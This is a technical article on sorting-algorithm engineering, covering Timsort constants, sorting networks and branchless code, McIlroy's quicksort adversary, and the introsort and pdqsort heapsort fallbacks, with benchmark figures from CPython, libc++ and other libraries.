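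Halving a list length of 32,769 ten times gives 32 and 1/1,024. The leftover fraction grows by 1/1,024 with each run and reaches a whole element only at the last run, so the list has 1,023 runs of 32 elements and one of 33. The guarantee covers only random data, because a natural run longer than the minimum keeps its own length.

The code in CPython's *Change how sorting picks minimum run length* avoids fractions. For 315 elements, it adds 315 to a running value for each run, divides by 8 to get the run's length, and carries the remainder over to the next run. The commit is dated 27 June 2025 in the history of *Objects/listsort.txt* (Peters, 2025). The new scheme is in Python 3.15, whose release date is 9 October 2026 (Python, 2026).

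According to the news entry in the commit, sorting random lists "will often run a bit faster". But in *Sorting adaptivity improvement*, a forum thread started by dg-pb, Peters wrote that he had checked the scheme in "despite not measuring any speed difference". He usually asks for a gain of at least 10 per cent in important cases, but he made an exception because the new scheme replaced a rough heuristic with something provably well behaved.

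Powersort probably explains why the gain was too small to measure. By 2025 its merge order was already correcting most of the imbalance caused by the choice of run length. With 66 equal runs, it finishes by merging two halves of 1,056 elements each, instead of 2,048 elements with 64. That reduces the merging work in the 2,112 example from 14,464 to 12,800, only 1 per cent above the balanced total. For 32,769 random elements, the formulas for average comparisons in the previous section give about 448,200 comparisons under powersort with the old rule and about 447,800 with the new one.

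### A constant that adjusts itself

Another tuned constant controls how Timsort merges. Timsort normally compares the front elements of the two runs and moves the smaller one. If the same run supplies the smaller element 7 times in a row, Timsort switches to galloping. It compares the front element of one run with the elements at positions 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on in the other, then uses binary search within the gap to find where that element belongs. It can then move everything before that point in one block.

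A linear search takes i + 1 comparisons to find that an element belongs at position i, and galloping takes 2⌊log2 i⌋ + 2 for i ≥ 1. Galloping takes one more comparison at positions 2 and 4, the same number at the other positions below 6, and fewer from position 6 onwards. On random data, the element belongs at position 0 half the time and at position 1 a quarter of the time, so galloping seldom helps. On data with long stretches from one run, it saves many comparisons.

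No fixed threshold for galloping suits both random data and data with many repeated values, so Timsort starts at 7 and adjusts. It lowers the threshold while galloping helps and raises it by one each time galloping stops helping. On random data the threshold soon becomes so high that galloping almost never starts, and on a list with only four distinct values it can fall to 1.

The first edition of the notes described a fixed threshold. A later edition, with an adjustable threshold, reports 3.5 per cent fewer comparisons (5.83 million instead of 6.05 million) for a list of 1,048,576 elements with four distinct values. On random data the difference is less than 0.1 per cent. Other revisions may account for part of the difference. Peters calls the adjustment a minor improvement over a fixed value.

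### Which inputs to measure

A constant or special case can fit the distribution of values in a benchmark too closely, as well as the input lengths. Before Timsort, Python used a hybrid based on samplesort, a variant of quicksort that picks its pivots from a sorted sample. The hybrid had special cases for large groups of equal elements. These worked so well on the benchmark's list with four evenly distributed values that, at 1,048,576 elements, the hybrid made 24 per cent fewer comparisons than Timsort. The special cases become less effective when some values are much more common than others. Timsort was more than twice as fast at sorting a real database of companies by the stock exchange on which each company traded.

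Timings from real applications are hard to get. In a later discussion of Python's garbage collector, *Reverting the incremental GC in Python 3.14 and 3.15*, Peters recalled that nearly all the timings he received while writing Timsort came from people running sortperf.py, and only one set came from a real application. He added that most serious slowdowns in sorting and memory allocation were first noticed when users asked about them on Stack Overflow.

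The thread by dg-pb shows how much the choice of test data matters at small sizes. In it, dg-pb proposes a version of binary insertion sort that uses the positions of earlier elements to guess where the next one belongs. For lists of 64 numbers, each number wrapped in its own list, the projected times were 64 per cent lower on almost sorted data and 15 per cent lower on Apple's share prices, but 17 per cent higher on random data. At 1,000 elements the penalty on random data disappeared, because the proposed sort mostly stops using the new method when it doesn't help.

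These were projections from separately compiled functions. Peters replied that nothing goes into the sort without timing a real CPython implementation, "which always turns up surprises". A follow-up post, *Soliciting sorters*, asked people to try the code on their own workloads and report the results, so companies would not have to share their data.

### Thresholds in other libraries

The base case in most compiled libraries is plain insertion sort, with lower thresholds than CPython's.

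| Sort | Size rule | Base case |
|---|---|---|
| Sedgewick's quicksort (1970s) | Pieces of up to 9 elements | Insertion sort |
| First C++ library, quicksort | Pieces of fewer than 16 | Insertion sort, in one final pass |
| Go (2022), pdqsort | Pieces of up to 12 | Insertion sort |
| Rust, ipnsort | Whole lists of up to 20 | Insertion sort |
| Java, Timsort | Short runs extended to between 16 and 32 | Binary insertion sort |
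| CPython, Timsort | Whole lists under 64; short runs extended to between 32 and 64 | Binary insertion sort |

Tim Peters gave the Java figures from memory in a message to Python's developers (Peters 2016, *Drastically improving list.sort() for lists of strings/ints*). He recalled that the shorter range had worked marginally better in Java because Java compares objects faster than CPython does.

The numbers measure different things. Go's 12 applies to every piece that partitioning produces, Rust's 20 applies to the list a caller passes in, and Timsort's minimum run length is the length to which it extends short runs.

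How slow comparisons should change the threshold also depends on the base-case algorithm. At 16 elements, plain insertion sort makes many more comparisons than merging does, so slow comparisons are a reason to lower the threshold. Binary insertion sort makes 299 comparisons for 64 elements, against 305 for merging, so slow comparisons are a mild reason to raise it. A threshold copied from one library to another may therefore be wrong even on the same processor.

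### Old constants on newer machines

In the 2016 exchange, a developer asked whether anyone had repeated the tests for Timsort's constant on new hardware. Peters answered that the best value depended much more on how long a comparison takes relative to copying a pointer than on the processor's architecture. If comparisons had become much faster, a smaller range might make sense, and if they had become slower, a larger one. He did not believe anyone had retested it.

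Both costs have since changed. CPython's fast comparisons for lists of a single type favor shorter runs. Copying pointers now takes so little time that, as Peters wrote in the 2025 thread, it hardly seems to matter any more. This lowers a in the cost model, which favors longer runs. Only new timings could show which effect is larger.

Running time changes little near the optimum, so an outdated minimum does limited harm in the meantime. If the best minimum for today's machines were 128 instead of 32, the loss under the model would be 0.92b per element, or about 6 per cent on a list of a million. Quicksort's thresholds have also changed little, from Sedgewick's 9 in the 1970s to 12 in Go and 20 in Rust.

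Changes in hardware and comparison speed may matter more for the choice of base case than for its threshold. Peters's results for 16 to 128 came from binary insertion sort at a time when every comparison in Python was slow. Plain insertion sort can now be slightly faster for floating-point numbers, and the old tests don't show where its threshold should be. Peters also warned that speed differences vary with the processor, the compiler and its version, and the options used to build Python. Retuning on a single machine could therefore fit the constant to that machine, much as 32 once fitted input sizes that were powers of two.

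## Sorting networks and fixed-size routines for a handful of elements

A sorting network sorts every input of one given length with the same compare-and-swap steps in the same order. Insertion sort instead decides how far to move each element as it runs, and the processor has to predict each decision. Some libraries use small networks as a base case, while others have tried them and stayed with insertion sort.

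### Comparators on wires

In the usual drawing, each element travels from left to right along its own wire. A vertical link between two wires is one compare-and-swap, which leaves the smaller value on the upper wire and the larger on the lower. The literature calls this link a comparator, but it has nothing to do with the comparator function that a caller passes to a sort. This network sorts four elements in five steps:

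```
wire 1  --o-----o--------
          |     |
wire 2  --o-----|--o--o--
                |  |  |
wire 3  -----o--o--|--o--
             |     |
wire 4  -----o-----o-----
```

With the input 4, 2, 3, 1, every step makes a swap:

| Step | Compares wires | Wire 1 | Wire 2 | Wire 3 | Wire 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 and 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
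| 3 | 1 and 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 and 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 and 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The first four steps bring the smallest value to wire 1 and the largest to wire 4, and the last step puts the middle two in order. Steps 1 and 2 share no wires, so a processor can run them at the same time, and the same is true of steps 3 and 4. The network's size, its number of steps, is five, and its depth, the number of rounds, is three.

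The smallest networks for 3, 4 and 5 elements use 3, 5 and 9 comparisons. Four elements can be in 24 orders and four comparisons have only 16 possible outcomes, so any comparison sort needs at least five in the worst case. For five elements, a method that chooses each comparison based on earlier results needs only seven, two fewer than the network, whose sequence of comparisons is fixed.

Proving that a sorting network uses the fewest possible compare-exchange steps quickly becomes difficult as the number of elements grows. In *Engineering Faster Sorters for Small Sets of Items*, Timo Bingmann, Jasper Marianczuk and Peter Sanders gave ten as the largest length with a proven optimum, which is 29 steps. That network has a depth of nine, and reducing the depth to seven, the minimum, takes 31 steps. In *Changing std::sort at Google's Scale and Beyond*, Danila Kutenin cites a proof by Jannis Harder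 for 11 and 12 elements and describes longer lengths as open.

Sorting networks don't make meaningfully fewer comparisons than insertion sort. Insertion sort averages 29.6 comparisons on ten random elements, by the formula given earlier, and the best network makes 29. If the ten elements are already in order, insertion sort makes nine comparisons, while the network still makes 29.

### The 0-1 principle

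A network that sorts every list of 0s and 1s also sorts every list of arbitrary values. This is the 0-1 principle, and it means that testing 2^n inputs is enough to check a network on n wires.

A sorting network that fails on any list also fails on some list of 0s and 1s. Suppose the network leaves a larger value y ahead of a smaller value x. Replacing each element of the input by 1 if it is at least y and by 0 otherwise never reverses the order of two elements, so making the replacement before a compare-and-swap gives the same result as making it afterwards. This holds for each step in turn, and so for the whole network. The network's output for the list of 0s and 1s therefore has a 1 in y's position, ahead of a 0 in x's position.

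For four wires there are 16 possible lists of 0s and 1s. Five of them are already in order, and a compare-and-swap never disturbs a sorted list, so 11 checks are enough. For 16 wires there are 65,536 such lists, compared with about 21 trillion possible orders of 16 different elements.

Without its last step, the network above still sorts 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4, 3, 2, 1 correctly, so a tester who tried only a sorted list and a reversed one would see no fault. It fails on 16 of the 24 possible orders. It also fails on four lists of 0s and 1s, including 0, 1, 0, 1, which the four remaining steps leave unchanged.

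A fixed-size routine for a handful of elements can be tested in a fraction of a second on every input that matters. Most code has too many possible inputs for this. For the general path of a sort, even lists of 21 elements have about 5 × 10^19 orders. Exhaustive testing works only if the routine does nothing with its elements except compare them with each other and move them. If it also compared an element with the constant 17, it could sort every test list and still fail on lists containing 17.

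### From a network to code without branches

The obvious way to write a compare-and-swap is "if b is less than a, swap them". A compiler may turn this into a conditional jump, and on random data the processor guesses wrong about half the time. In that case a network is no better than insertion sort. Processors also have conditional-move instructions (cmov on Intel and AMD chips, csel on ARM), which copy one register to another only if the last comparison had a given result. With these, a compare-and-swap takes four instructions:

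```
t = a                      # mov:  keep a copy of a
compare b with a           # cmp:  record the result in the flags
a = b, if b was smaller    # cmov: reads the recorded result
b = t, if b was smaller    # cmov: reads the same result
```

The processor executes all four instructions every time, and the comparison only affects which values end up in the registers, so there is no branch to predict. But a conditional move has to wait for the comparison, whereas after a correctly predicted jump the processor has already gone ahead. Branchless code therefore gains most on unpredictable data and may be slower on nearly sorted data.

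Kutenin counts the instructions this takes for libc++, the LLVM compiler project's C++ library. Each element needs one instruction to load it from memory and one to store it back.

| Elements | Compare-and-swaps | Instructions for them | Loads and stores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| 4 | 5 | 20 | 8 | 28 |
| 5 | 9 | 36 | 10 | 46 |

These totals can sometimes be reduced. If elements 2 and 3 are already in order, for example, a routine can put element 1 in its place with seven instructions instead of the eight needed for two compare-and-swaps. AlphaDev, a reinforcement-learning system from DeepMind, found such savings, and libc++'s routines for three and five elements now take 17 and 43 instructions.

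Ullrich and Hack (2024), in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, searched systematically for the shortest routines that use only moves, comparisons and conditional moves between registers. They found that three elements need 11 instructions, one fewer than the network takes. For four elements, the network's 20 is the minimum, which they proved by ruling out every 19-instruction program in a two-week search. For five elements they give about 33, without a proof. Adding loads and stores brings the totals to 17, 28 and 43, the same as in libc++. These limits apply only to programs made of those instructions. Neri (2023), in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*, gives a branchless routine for three numbers that has only 15 instructions.

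Removing one instruction rarely makes a measurable difference, because the removed instruction is a plain register copy, which processors handle in almost no time. According to Kutenin, the change to libc++ made integer sorting 2 to 3 per cent faster in the benchmarks, and most of that came from replacing branching code with branchless code.

### Checking the shorter routines

Code made up only of the four-instruction groups above does exactly what its network does, so the 0-1 principle covers it. The shorter routines also apply conditional moves to values other than the two just compared, and then the principle can fail. The AlphaDev paper, *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023), gives a 26-instruction program that sorts all 16 lists of four 0s and 1s. On the input 4, 3, 2, 1 it produces 2, 2, 3, 4, losing the 1 and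 duplicating the 2. Lists of 0s and 1s contain so many equal elements that copying the wrong one often doesn't change the output.

Mankowitz and colleagues prove that the principle still holds if every conditional move works on values within the range of the two values last compared. Without that condition, a tester has to try every order of the elements, including those with ties:

| Elements | Lists of 0s and 1s | Orders without ties | Orders with ties included |
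|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 13 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 | 75 |
| 5 | 32 | 120 | 541 |
| 8 | 256 | 40,320 | 545,835 |

Ullrich and Hack test only the orders without ties, on the grounds that the order of equal elements doesn't matter. But a program can handle all of those correctly and still fail on a tie. Here is one for two elements, which uses only the instructions they allow:

```
t = 0
compare a with b
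t = a, if a was smaller
t = b, if a was larger
b = a, if a was larger
a = t
```

One two-element routine sorts 1, 2 and 2, 1 correctly, but given 5, 5, it makes none of its conditional moves and returns 0, 5. The three-element routine that Ullrich and Hack print handles ties correctly, but their test does not guarantee this.

Testing a fixed-size sorting routine on every input becomes impractical as the number of elements grows. The documentation of djbsort (2026), a sorting library, describes a tool that verifies compiled code made of minimum and maximum operations for all possible inputs, and reports that the time this takes is acceptable for 1,024 elements. Nobody could run all 2^1024 lists of zeros and ones, so such a tool has to analyze the operations.

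### Do networks beat insertion sort?

When timed on their own, sorting networks are clearly faster than insertion sort. Bingmann and colleagues sorted random lists of 2 to 16 items on two Intel processors, one AMD and one ARM. Each item was a 64-bit number with a 64-bit reference attached. When the lists lay one after another in memory and were not already in the cache, the fastest insertion sort took on average 2.26 times as long as the fastest network.

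Nearly all of this advantage comes from the conditional moves. Bingmann and colleagues ranked routines by how long each took relative to the fastest one for the same length, averaged over all lengths and machines. When lists were sorted repeatedly in the same place, networks with the fewest steps took 1.12 times as long as the fastest routine if they used conditional moves, and 2.33 times as long if they used an ordinary "if" and a swap. Textbook insertion sort took 2.45 times as long.

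Sorting networks lose most of their speed advantage inside a quicksort. Bingmann and colleagues modified the introsort of the GNU C++ library to call a network on pieces of up to 16 elements. On 16,384 items, it ran 4 to 9 per cent faster with the best networks than with insertion sort called in the same way. They attribute the small gain to code size. A network needs separate code for each length, so routines for 2 to 16 elements took up 6 to 36 kilobytes, compared with at most 200 bytes for insertion sort. The instruction cache of the Intel machines holds 32 kilobytes, so each switch from partitioning to a network may push the partitioning code out of the cache.

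The small share of time spent on base cases explains more of it. By their own measurements, quicksort spent only 13 to 20 per cent of its time there, so making that part 2.26 times as fast saves 7 to 11 per cent of the total. Code size can therefore account for only a few percentage points. They also cite the AMD machine, which has a 64-kilobyte instruction cache and gained the most over the library's unmodified sort, 12.7 per cent. But the unmodified sort runs insertion sort once over the whole list at the end, which they found slower than sorting each piece immediately. Compared with insertion sort on each piece, the AMD machine gained 5 to 9 per cent, about as much as the Intel machines.

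*Applying Sorting Networks to Synthesize Optimized Sorting Libraries* reports somewhat larger gains. On lists of 10,000 elements, using insertion sort as the base case reduced quicksort's running time by 2 to 12 per cent, depending on the threshold, and using branchless networks reduced it by 7 to 23 per cent. At the best settings, the version with networks took about an eighth less time than the version with insertion sort. Aly, Jensen and ElAarag (2025) report in *Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance by Utilizing Alphadev's* that quicksort with AlphaDev's routines for 3 to 5 elements ran 1.5 times as fast as classical quicksort on sorted lists of 10,000. Classical quicksort has no base case, so that figure combines the benefit of having any cutoff with the benefit of networks.

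The base case should matter more when partitioning has few unpredictable branches. Bingmann and colleagues tested this with a sort for up to 256 items that divides the list without branching, and networks beat insertion sort by 10 to 20 per cent. Peters could not beat insertion sort with networks in pdqsort, even though it also partitions largely without branches. He suspected that the networks' code size was the cause but gives no timings. Another possible reason is that his compiler turned the swaps into jumps. In the tests by Bingmann and colleagues, networks compiled that way did no better than insertion sort.

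### Which conditions favour which

Sorting networks suit numbers, which fit in a register and take one instruction to compare. If the caller's comparison function has to look through two strings, the function itself branches, and using conditional moves afterwards does little to help. The saving from predictable control flow is then small compared with the time spent in the function, so the number of comparisons matters more. Insertion sort averages 7.7 comparisons for five random elements, while the network always makes 9.

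Insertion sort is fastest on a sorted piece, while a network makes the same comparisons whatever the input order. A library whose users often sort nearly ordered data therefore has less to gain from networks. Bingmann and colleagues measured only random numbers and left sorted and reversed inputs to later work.

Stable sorts can't use the smallest networks. If the input to the four-element network is 2, 2, 1, 3, step 3 swaps the first 2 with the 1, which puts the first 2 behind the second, and no later step restores their order. A network that compares only neighbouring wires is stable, but it needs 6 steps for four elements and 10 for five, as many comparisons as insertion sort makes in its worst case. Stability doesn't matter for plain integers, because equal integers are indistinguishable.

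Libraries can limit code size by using networks for only a few lengths. Libc++ has fixed-size routines for up to five elements and uses insertion sort for longer inputs, up to 30 elements for simple types. Rust's ipnsort uses insertion sort when the caller's whole list is short, but for integers and other small, simple types it uses networks to help sort the short pieces left by partitioning.

Sorting networks help vectorised sorts the most. Vector instructions work on several numbers at once, and a compare-and-swap takes three instructions: a copy, a minimum and a maximum. If four vector registers hold four numbers each, the five compare-and-swaps of the network above take 15 instructions and sort four columns of four numbers at once. The program then merges the columns. Insertion sort can't easily sort the columns together, because each would need a different number of shifts. According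 to the survey by Bingmann and colleagues, researchers have built vectorised sorts on networks since at least 2007, including one that sorts up to 16 elements with Intel's 512-bit instructions and another that handles blocks of 256.

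## The heapsort fallback against quicksort's worst case

A fast base case helps only if partitioning soon produces short pieces. When quicksort keeps choosing bad pivots, the pieces stay long and it spends nearly all its time partitioning. The heapsort fallback limits the time lost this way.

### How bad pivots add up

If every partition removes only s elements and leaves the rest together, the first partition makes about n comparisons, the next about n − s, and so on for n/s partitions. The average is n/2, so the total is about n²/(2s). If the pivot is always the first element and the list is already in order, s is 1. Sorting 10,000 elements then takes about 50 million comparisons, compared with 156,000 on average for a random list.

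Median-of-three pivots prevent this on sorted lists, but not on lists like this one of 16 elements, built by a rule that Musser gives:

```
1  9  3  11  5  13  7  15  2  4  6  8  10  12  14  16
```

The first, middle and last elements are 1, 2 and 16, so the pivot is 2. Partitioning swaps the 2 with the 9 and separates only the 1 and the 2 from the rest. The remaining 14 elements begin with 3, have 4 in the middle and end with 16, so the next pivot is 4, and partitioning again separates only two elements. Musser proves that if N is a multiple of 4, the first N/4 partitions of an N-element list built this way each remove just two elements. Those partitions alone make about 3N²/16 comparisons, or 768 million for 64,000 elements. Musser counted 770 million for the whole sort.

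Such lists can also exhaust memory, because a simple recursive quicksort makes a nested call for each partition. A reader who solved the exercise in Programming Praxis' *A Median-Of-Three Killer Sequence* (2016) had to enlarge the program's stack to prevent an overflow. Careful versions avoid this by recursing on the shorter side and looping on the longer one, but they still take quadratic time.

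Musser accepted that these lists are probably rare in real applications, but suggested that they may be more common than their share of all n! orders implies, because a short program can generate them. Some theorists have proposed a probability distribution that favours lists with short descriptions, and under that distribution quicksort takes quadratic time even on average.

### McIlroy's adversary

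Musser's list triggers quicksort's worst case for one particular way of choosing pivots, and McIlroy's *A Killer Adversary for Quicksort* (1999) describes a method that does so for almost any way of choosing them. The C library's `qsort` gets the elements' order only by calling the comparator, so McIlroy wrote a comparator that sets their values only while the sort is running.

An item whose value is still undecided is "gas", and one with a fixed value is "solid". All items start as gas. In outline:

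```
compare(x, y):
    if x and y are both gas:
        if x == candidate: freeze(x)      # gives x the next value: 0, 1, 2, ...
        else:              freeze(y)
    if x is gas:      candidate = x
    else if y is gas: candidate = y
    return the order of x and y           # gas counts as larger than any solid value
```

The variable `candidate` holds the presumed pivot. During partitioning, the pivot takes part in every comparison. If the pivot is still gas, its first comparison with another gas item freezes one of the two. If the other item is frozen, the pivot becomes the candidate, and its next comparison with a gas item freezes it. Once frozen, the pivot has a fixed value and every remaining gas item compares as larger, so nearly the whole piece ends up on the pivot's high side.

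Take six items, a to f, and a quicksort that uses the middle item, d, as its pivot:

| Comparison | Value fixed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| d with a | a = 0 | a is smaller |
| d with b | d = 1 | b is larger |
| d with c | none | c is larger |
| d with e | none | e is larger |
| d with f | none | f is larger |

If partitioning keeps the larger items in order, the next piece is b, c, e, f, with e as the pivot. Partitioning it takes three comparisons, which set b to 2 and e to 3. One more comparison sets f to 4, and c keeps the gas value, 5. The sort has made 5 + 3 + 1 = 9 comparisons, which is n²/4. McIlroy's comparator forced exactly n²/4 comparisons, rounded up, from the `qsort` in Digital Unix, which also used the middle item as the pivot.

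The fixed values form an ordinary list, in this case 0, 2, 5, 1, 3, 4. A routine without random choices will repeat the same bad partitions when it later sorts this list with a normal comparator. An attacker can therefore prepare the list offline and send it to a program that uses the same library.

Choosing pivots at random doesn't protect a sort from an adversarial comparator, which reacts to whatever pivot comes up. The comments in OpenBSD's *antiqsort.c* give 8,388,649 comparisons for a random-pivot quicksort on 4,096 items, which is almost exactly n²/2. A saved copy of the list the comparator produces would be mostly harmless on the next run because the pivots would be different.

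Sampling more elements for the pivot only increases s in the formula above. With a median of three, the comparator freezes one item that goes to the low side and one that becomes the pivot, so s is 2, and McIlroy measured 0.25n² comparisons. Bentley and McIlroy's sort samples more elements, and each partition of a long piece removes six elements. The formula predicts 0.083n² comparisons for it, and McIlroy measured 0.088n².

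McIlroy's method requires a quicksort that chooses each pivot with a fixed number of comparisons, involves the pivot in every comparison during partitioning, and compares only elements of the input. He wrote that every quicksort he had seen met these conditions. Against insertion sort, his comparator forced only n − 1 comparisons, the fewest possible.

According to *Changing std::sort at Google's Scale and Beyond*, McIlroy's work influenced the C++11 requirement that `std::sort` run in O(n log n) time in the worst case. Musser had argued that this was possible.

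### The depth limit and its proof

The proof that introsort's depth limit of 2 log2 n keeps it within O(n log n) time doesn't depend on the pivots at all.

Pieces at the same depth don't overlap, so partitioning all of them takes at most c₁n steps for some constant c₁. With at most 2 log2 n depths, partitioning takes at most 2c₁n log2 n steps in total. The pieces that go to heapsort don't overlap either. If their lengths are n₁, n₂, …, they add up to at most n, and heapsort takes at most c₂nᵢ log2 nᵢ steps on each, which is no more than c₂nᵢ log2 n. All the heapsorts together therefore take at most c₂n log2 n steps. Insertion sort with threshold k takes at most about nk. The total is at most about

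(2c₁ + c₂) n log2 n + nk

which is O(n log n) for a fixed k. The same argument works for any multiple of log2 n and for any O(n log n) algorithm in place of heapsort.

Musser chose the factor of 2 in the depth limit by experiment. If the limit is too low, introsort switches to heapsort on lists that quicksort would have handled well, and if it is too high, introsort wastes more work on bad lists. Twenty years later, developers of a libc++ patch tried limits from log2 n to 4 log2 n and also settled on about 2 log2 n (philnik, *Introsort based sorting function*, 2017).

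In OpenBSD's figures, the adversary comes close to this bound. For 4,096 items the limit is 24, and 24 partitions that remove almost nothing make about 98,000 comparisons. Heapsort alone makes 48,233, so the total would be about 146,000. Introsort's measured count was 151,580, about three times heapsort's but only 1/55 of random-pivot quicksort's.

Musser counted comparisons, assignments, and operations on positions in the list for all three algorithms. These are the totals for 64,000 elements, in millions:

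| | Random lists | Lists built against median-of-three |
|---|---|---|
| Introsort | 7.4 | 38.0 |
| Median-of-three quicksort | 7.4 | 2,311.9 |
| Heapsort | 31.4 | 31.5 |

On random lists, introsort and quicksort made the same number of comparisons at every length Musser tried, up to 1,024,000, so the fallback evidently never ran. On the bad lists, introsort did about 20 per cent more work than heapsort, because its first 30 partitions removed only 60 elements. Musser also timed the sorting of a bad list of 100,000 elements on a 70 MHz processor. Introsort took 0.83 seconds, and the quicksort in Hewlett-Packard's C++ library took 172 seconds.

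Checking the depth adds almost no running time. The depth limit keeps the stack small, so introsort no longer has to find the shorter side before each recursive call, and skipping that test makes up for the depth check.

Introsort is slower than quicksort on some lists. Musser built such lists by keeping the start of a pattern that causes bad partitions and shuffling the rest. Introsort reaches its depth limit on the bad partitions, then heapsorts the shuffled remainder, which quicksort would have sorted faster. This slowdown is limited to the usual speed gap between heapsort and quicksort, whereas the slowdown from having no fallback grows with the length of the list.

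### Seven years without a fallback in libc++

Libc++ dates from before the C++11 requirement, and its `std::sort` had no heapsort fallback. Orson Peters reported this in September 2014 in LLVM's *libc++ std::sort has O(n^2) worst case, standard mandates O(N log(N))*. He ran McIlroy's method against libc++ and against libstdc++, the GNU library, which uses introsort:

| Elements | Comparisons, libc++ | Comparisons, libstdc++ |
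|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 448,698 | 51,049 |
| 3,200 | 1,413,898 | 112,386 |
| 6,400 | 5,264,298 | 244,850 |

The list doubles in length between the last two rows. libc++'s count grows by a factor of 3.7, close to the 4 expected from quadratic growth, while the GNU library's count grows by a factor of 2.2.

Peters attached a patch. In March 2015 a maintainer replied that he was waiting for benchmarks to make sure the change would not slow the sort down. Another developer asked about progress in July 2016. The 2017 patch that tested different depth limits cut the time to sort an adversarial list of 65,536 numbers from 695 to 17 milliseconds and left the other benchmarks almost unchanged. One reviewer approved it and suggested a second approval, but the patch was never merged.

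Vaish's *Add introsort to avoid O(n^2) behavior* (2021) finally fixed the problem on 16 November 2021. On an adversarial list of 262,144 four-byte numbers (one megabyte), it cut the sorting time from 61,431 to 210 nanoseconds per element, or from 16 seconds to 0.055 seconds in total.

The benchmarks also show a small slowdown on short lists, of about 2.6 nanoseconds for one element, 5.8 for four and 8.8 for sixteen. This is consistent with a loop in the new code that computes log2 n by repeated halving before the sort checks the list's length. A later version of the LLVM source replaces the loop with a ready-made logarithm function and checks for empty lists, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

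*Changing std::sort at Google’s Scale and Beyond* reports that about one `std::sort` call in several thousand in Google's programs reached the heapsort fallback. The engineers found no statistically significant gain in speed, and concluded that quicksort works well on real data but remains open to attack. This makes the long delay easier to understand, since anyone who measured ordinary workloads would have seen no benefit from the patch.

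The change did make programs larger. C++ compilers generate a separate copy of `std::sort` for each combination of element type and comparator, and every copy now included the fallback. In May 2022 Zhao (2022) reported under the original code review that the change had made Chrome's Android package about 120 kilobytes larger. An attempt to stop the compiler from copying the function into its callers added another 40 kilobytes, according to the same review, archived as nilayvaish's *Add introsort to avoid O(n^2) behavior* (2021). Grieve (2022) added that sorting code made up more than 1 per cent of Chrome's program file on 32-bit ARM versions of Android. In August, Meenai (2022) reported large increases in Meta's Android apps too.

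In 1997, Musser estimated that introsort needs about twice as much code as quicksort alone, and warned that the extra code would matter most in a library that compiles many copies of the same routine.

### How pdqsort counts bad partitions

A depth limit counts every partition, but pdqsort counts only bad ones, in which the smaller side gets less than one eighth of the piece. The counter starts at log2 n and drops by one at each bad partition. When it reaches zero, pdqsort sorts the current piece with heapsort. Each side of a partition continues with its own copy of the counter, so bad partitions on one side don't lower the counter for the other.

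The O(n log n) bound still holds. Any chain of nested pieces contains at most log2 n bad partitions. Each side of a good partition has at most 7/8 of the elements, so the chain contains at most about 5.2 log2 n good ones. The depth is therefore at most about 6.2 log2 n, and the rest of the argument is the same as for introsort.

To choose the fraction, Peters compared the cost of uneven partitions with the cost of heapsort. If every partition puts a fraction p of the elements on one side, quicksort takes 1/H(p) times as long on large lists as it does with even splits, where

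H(p) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

H(p) is the entropy of the split, the average number of bits gained from one comparison with the pivot. It is one bit for an even split and less for a lopsided one, where most of the results are predictable. A sort with lopsided splits therefore needs more comparisons to determine the order.

| Smaller side's share | H(p) | Slowdown, 1/H(p) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
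| 1/4 | 0.81 | 1.2 |
| 1/5 | 0.72 | 1.4 |
| 1/8 | 0.54 | 1.8 |
| 1/16 | 0.34 | 3.0 |
| 1/100 | 0.08 | 12.4 |

According to the notes that accompany pdqsort, heapsort takes 1.8 to 2 times as long as quicksort. Quicksort would therefore become slower than heapsort roughly when its partitions kept leaving less than 1/8 of the elements on one side. A slowdown of exactly 2 corresponds to a share of 0.11, but a program can divide by 8 with a single bit shift. The comparison is approximate anyway, because heapsort's factor of 2 is relative to quicksort on random lists, which is slightly slower than quicksort with even splits. If heapsort became faster on future processors, or a library used a different fallback, the same formula would give a new fraction.

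The table also shows why one bad pivot does more harm than several mediocre ones. Going from 1/2 to 1/4 slows the sort by about 20 per cent, while going from 1/16 to 1/100 makes it four times as slow. After a bad partition, pdqsort therefore swaps a few elements at fixed positions on each side, so that the next pivot comes from a different sample. The swaps use no random numbers, so the sort always behaves the same way on the same list. An attacker can still construct a list that forces heapsort, but that only about doubles the running time. Peters suggests that those who prefer random choices swap in randomly chosen elements, but only after a bad partition, so that helpful patterns survive.

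Peters noticed in his tests that a sort often starts badly on a patterned list and then recovers. For a list of 1,048,576 elements, introsort allows 40 nested partitions and pdqsort allows 20 bad ones. Suppose the first 19 partitions remove two elements each and all later ones split their pieces in a 1 to 3 ratio. Introsort then has 21 levels left. After those levels, about 37 per cent of the elements are still in pieces longer than 16, which go to heapsort. Pdqsort counts only the first 19 partitions as bad, which is within its limit, so it finishes with quicksort and insertion sort.

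### A branch that ordinary tests seldom reach

Two lists of 1,000 elements both reach the size cutoff, but one may trigger the heapsort fallback and the other not. The fallback depends on how well the partitions have split the list, and the length only sets the allowance. The cutoff also speeds up ordinary lists, whereas removing the fallback from libc++ would have barely changed Google's measurements. The fallback is valuable because it guarantees that no list takes quadratic time.

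A test suite of random, sorted and reversed lists will run the base case thousands of times and may never run heapsort. If the fallback is missing, as it was in libc++, every output is still correct, and only a timing or comparison count on a list that triggers quicksort's worst case will expose the problem. A faulty fallback produces wrong output, but only on inputs that trigger it.

The GNU C library had a fault of the second kind. Its `qsort` needed a temporary buffer and switched to heapsort if it couldn't get the memory, which almost never happens. According to Chiu's *stdlib* patch (2024), this heapsort left two-element arrays unchanged, so they could come back in the wrong order. The library had a heapsort test, but it started at three elements because, according to a comment in the test, insertion sort handled shorter arrays. That was no longer true. The fix made heapsort handle two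 elements, and Chiu changed the test to start at that size.

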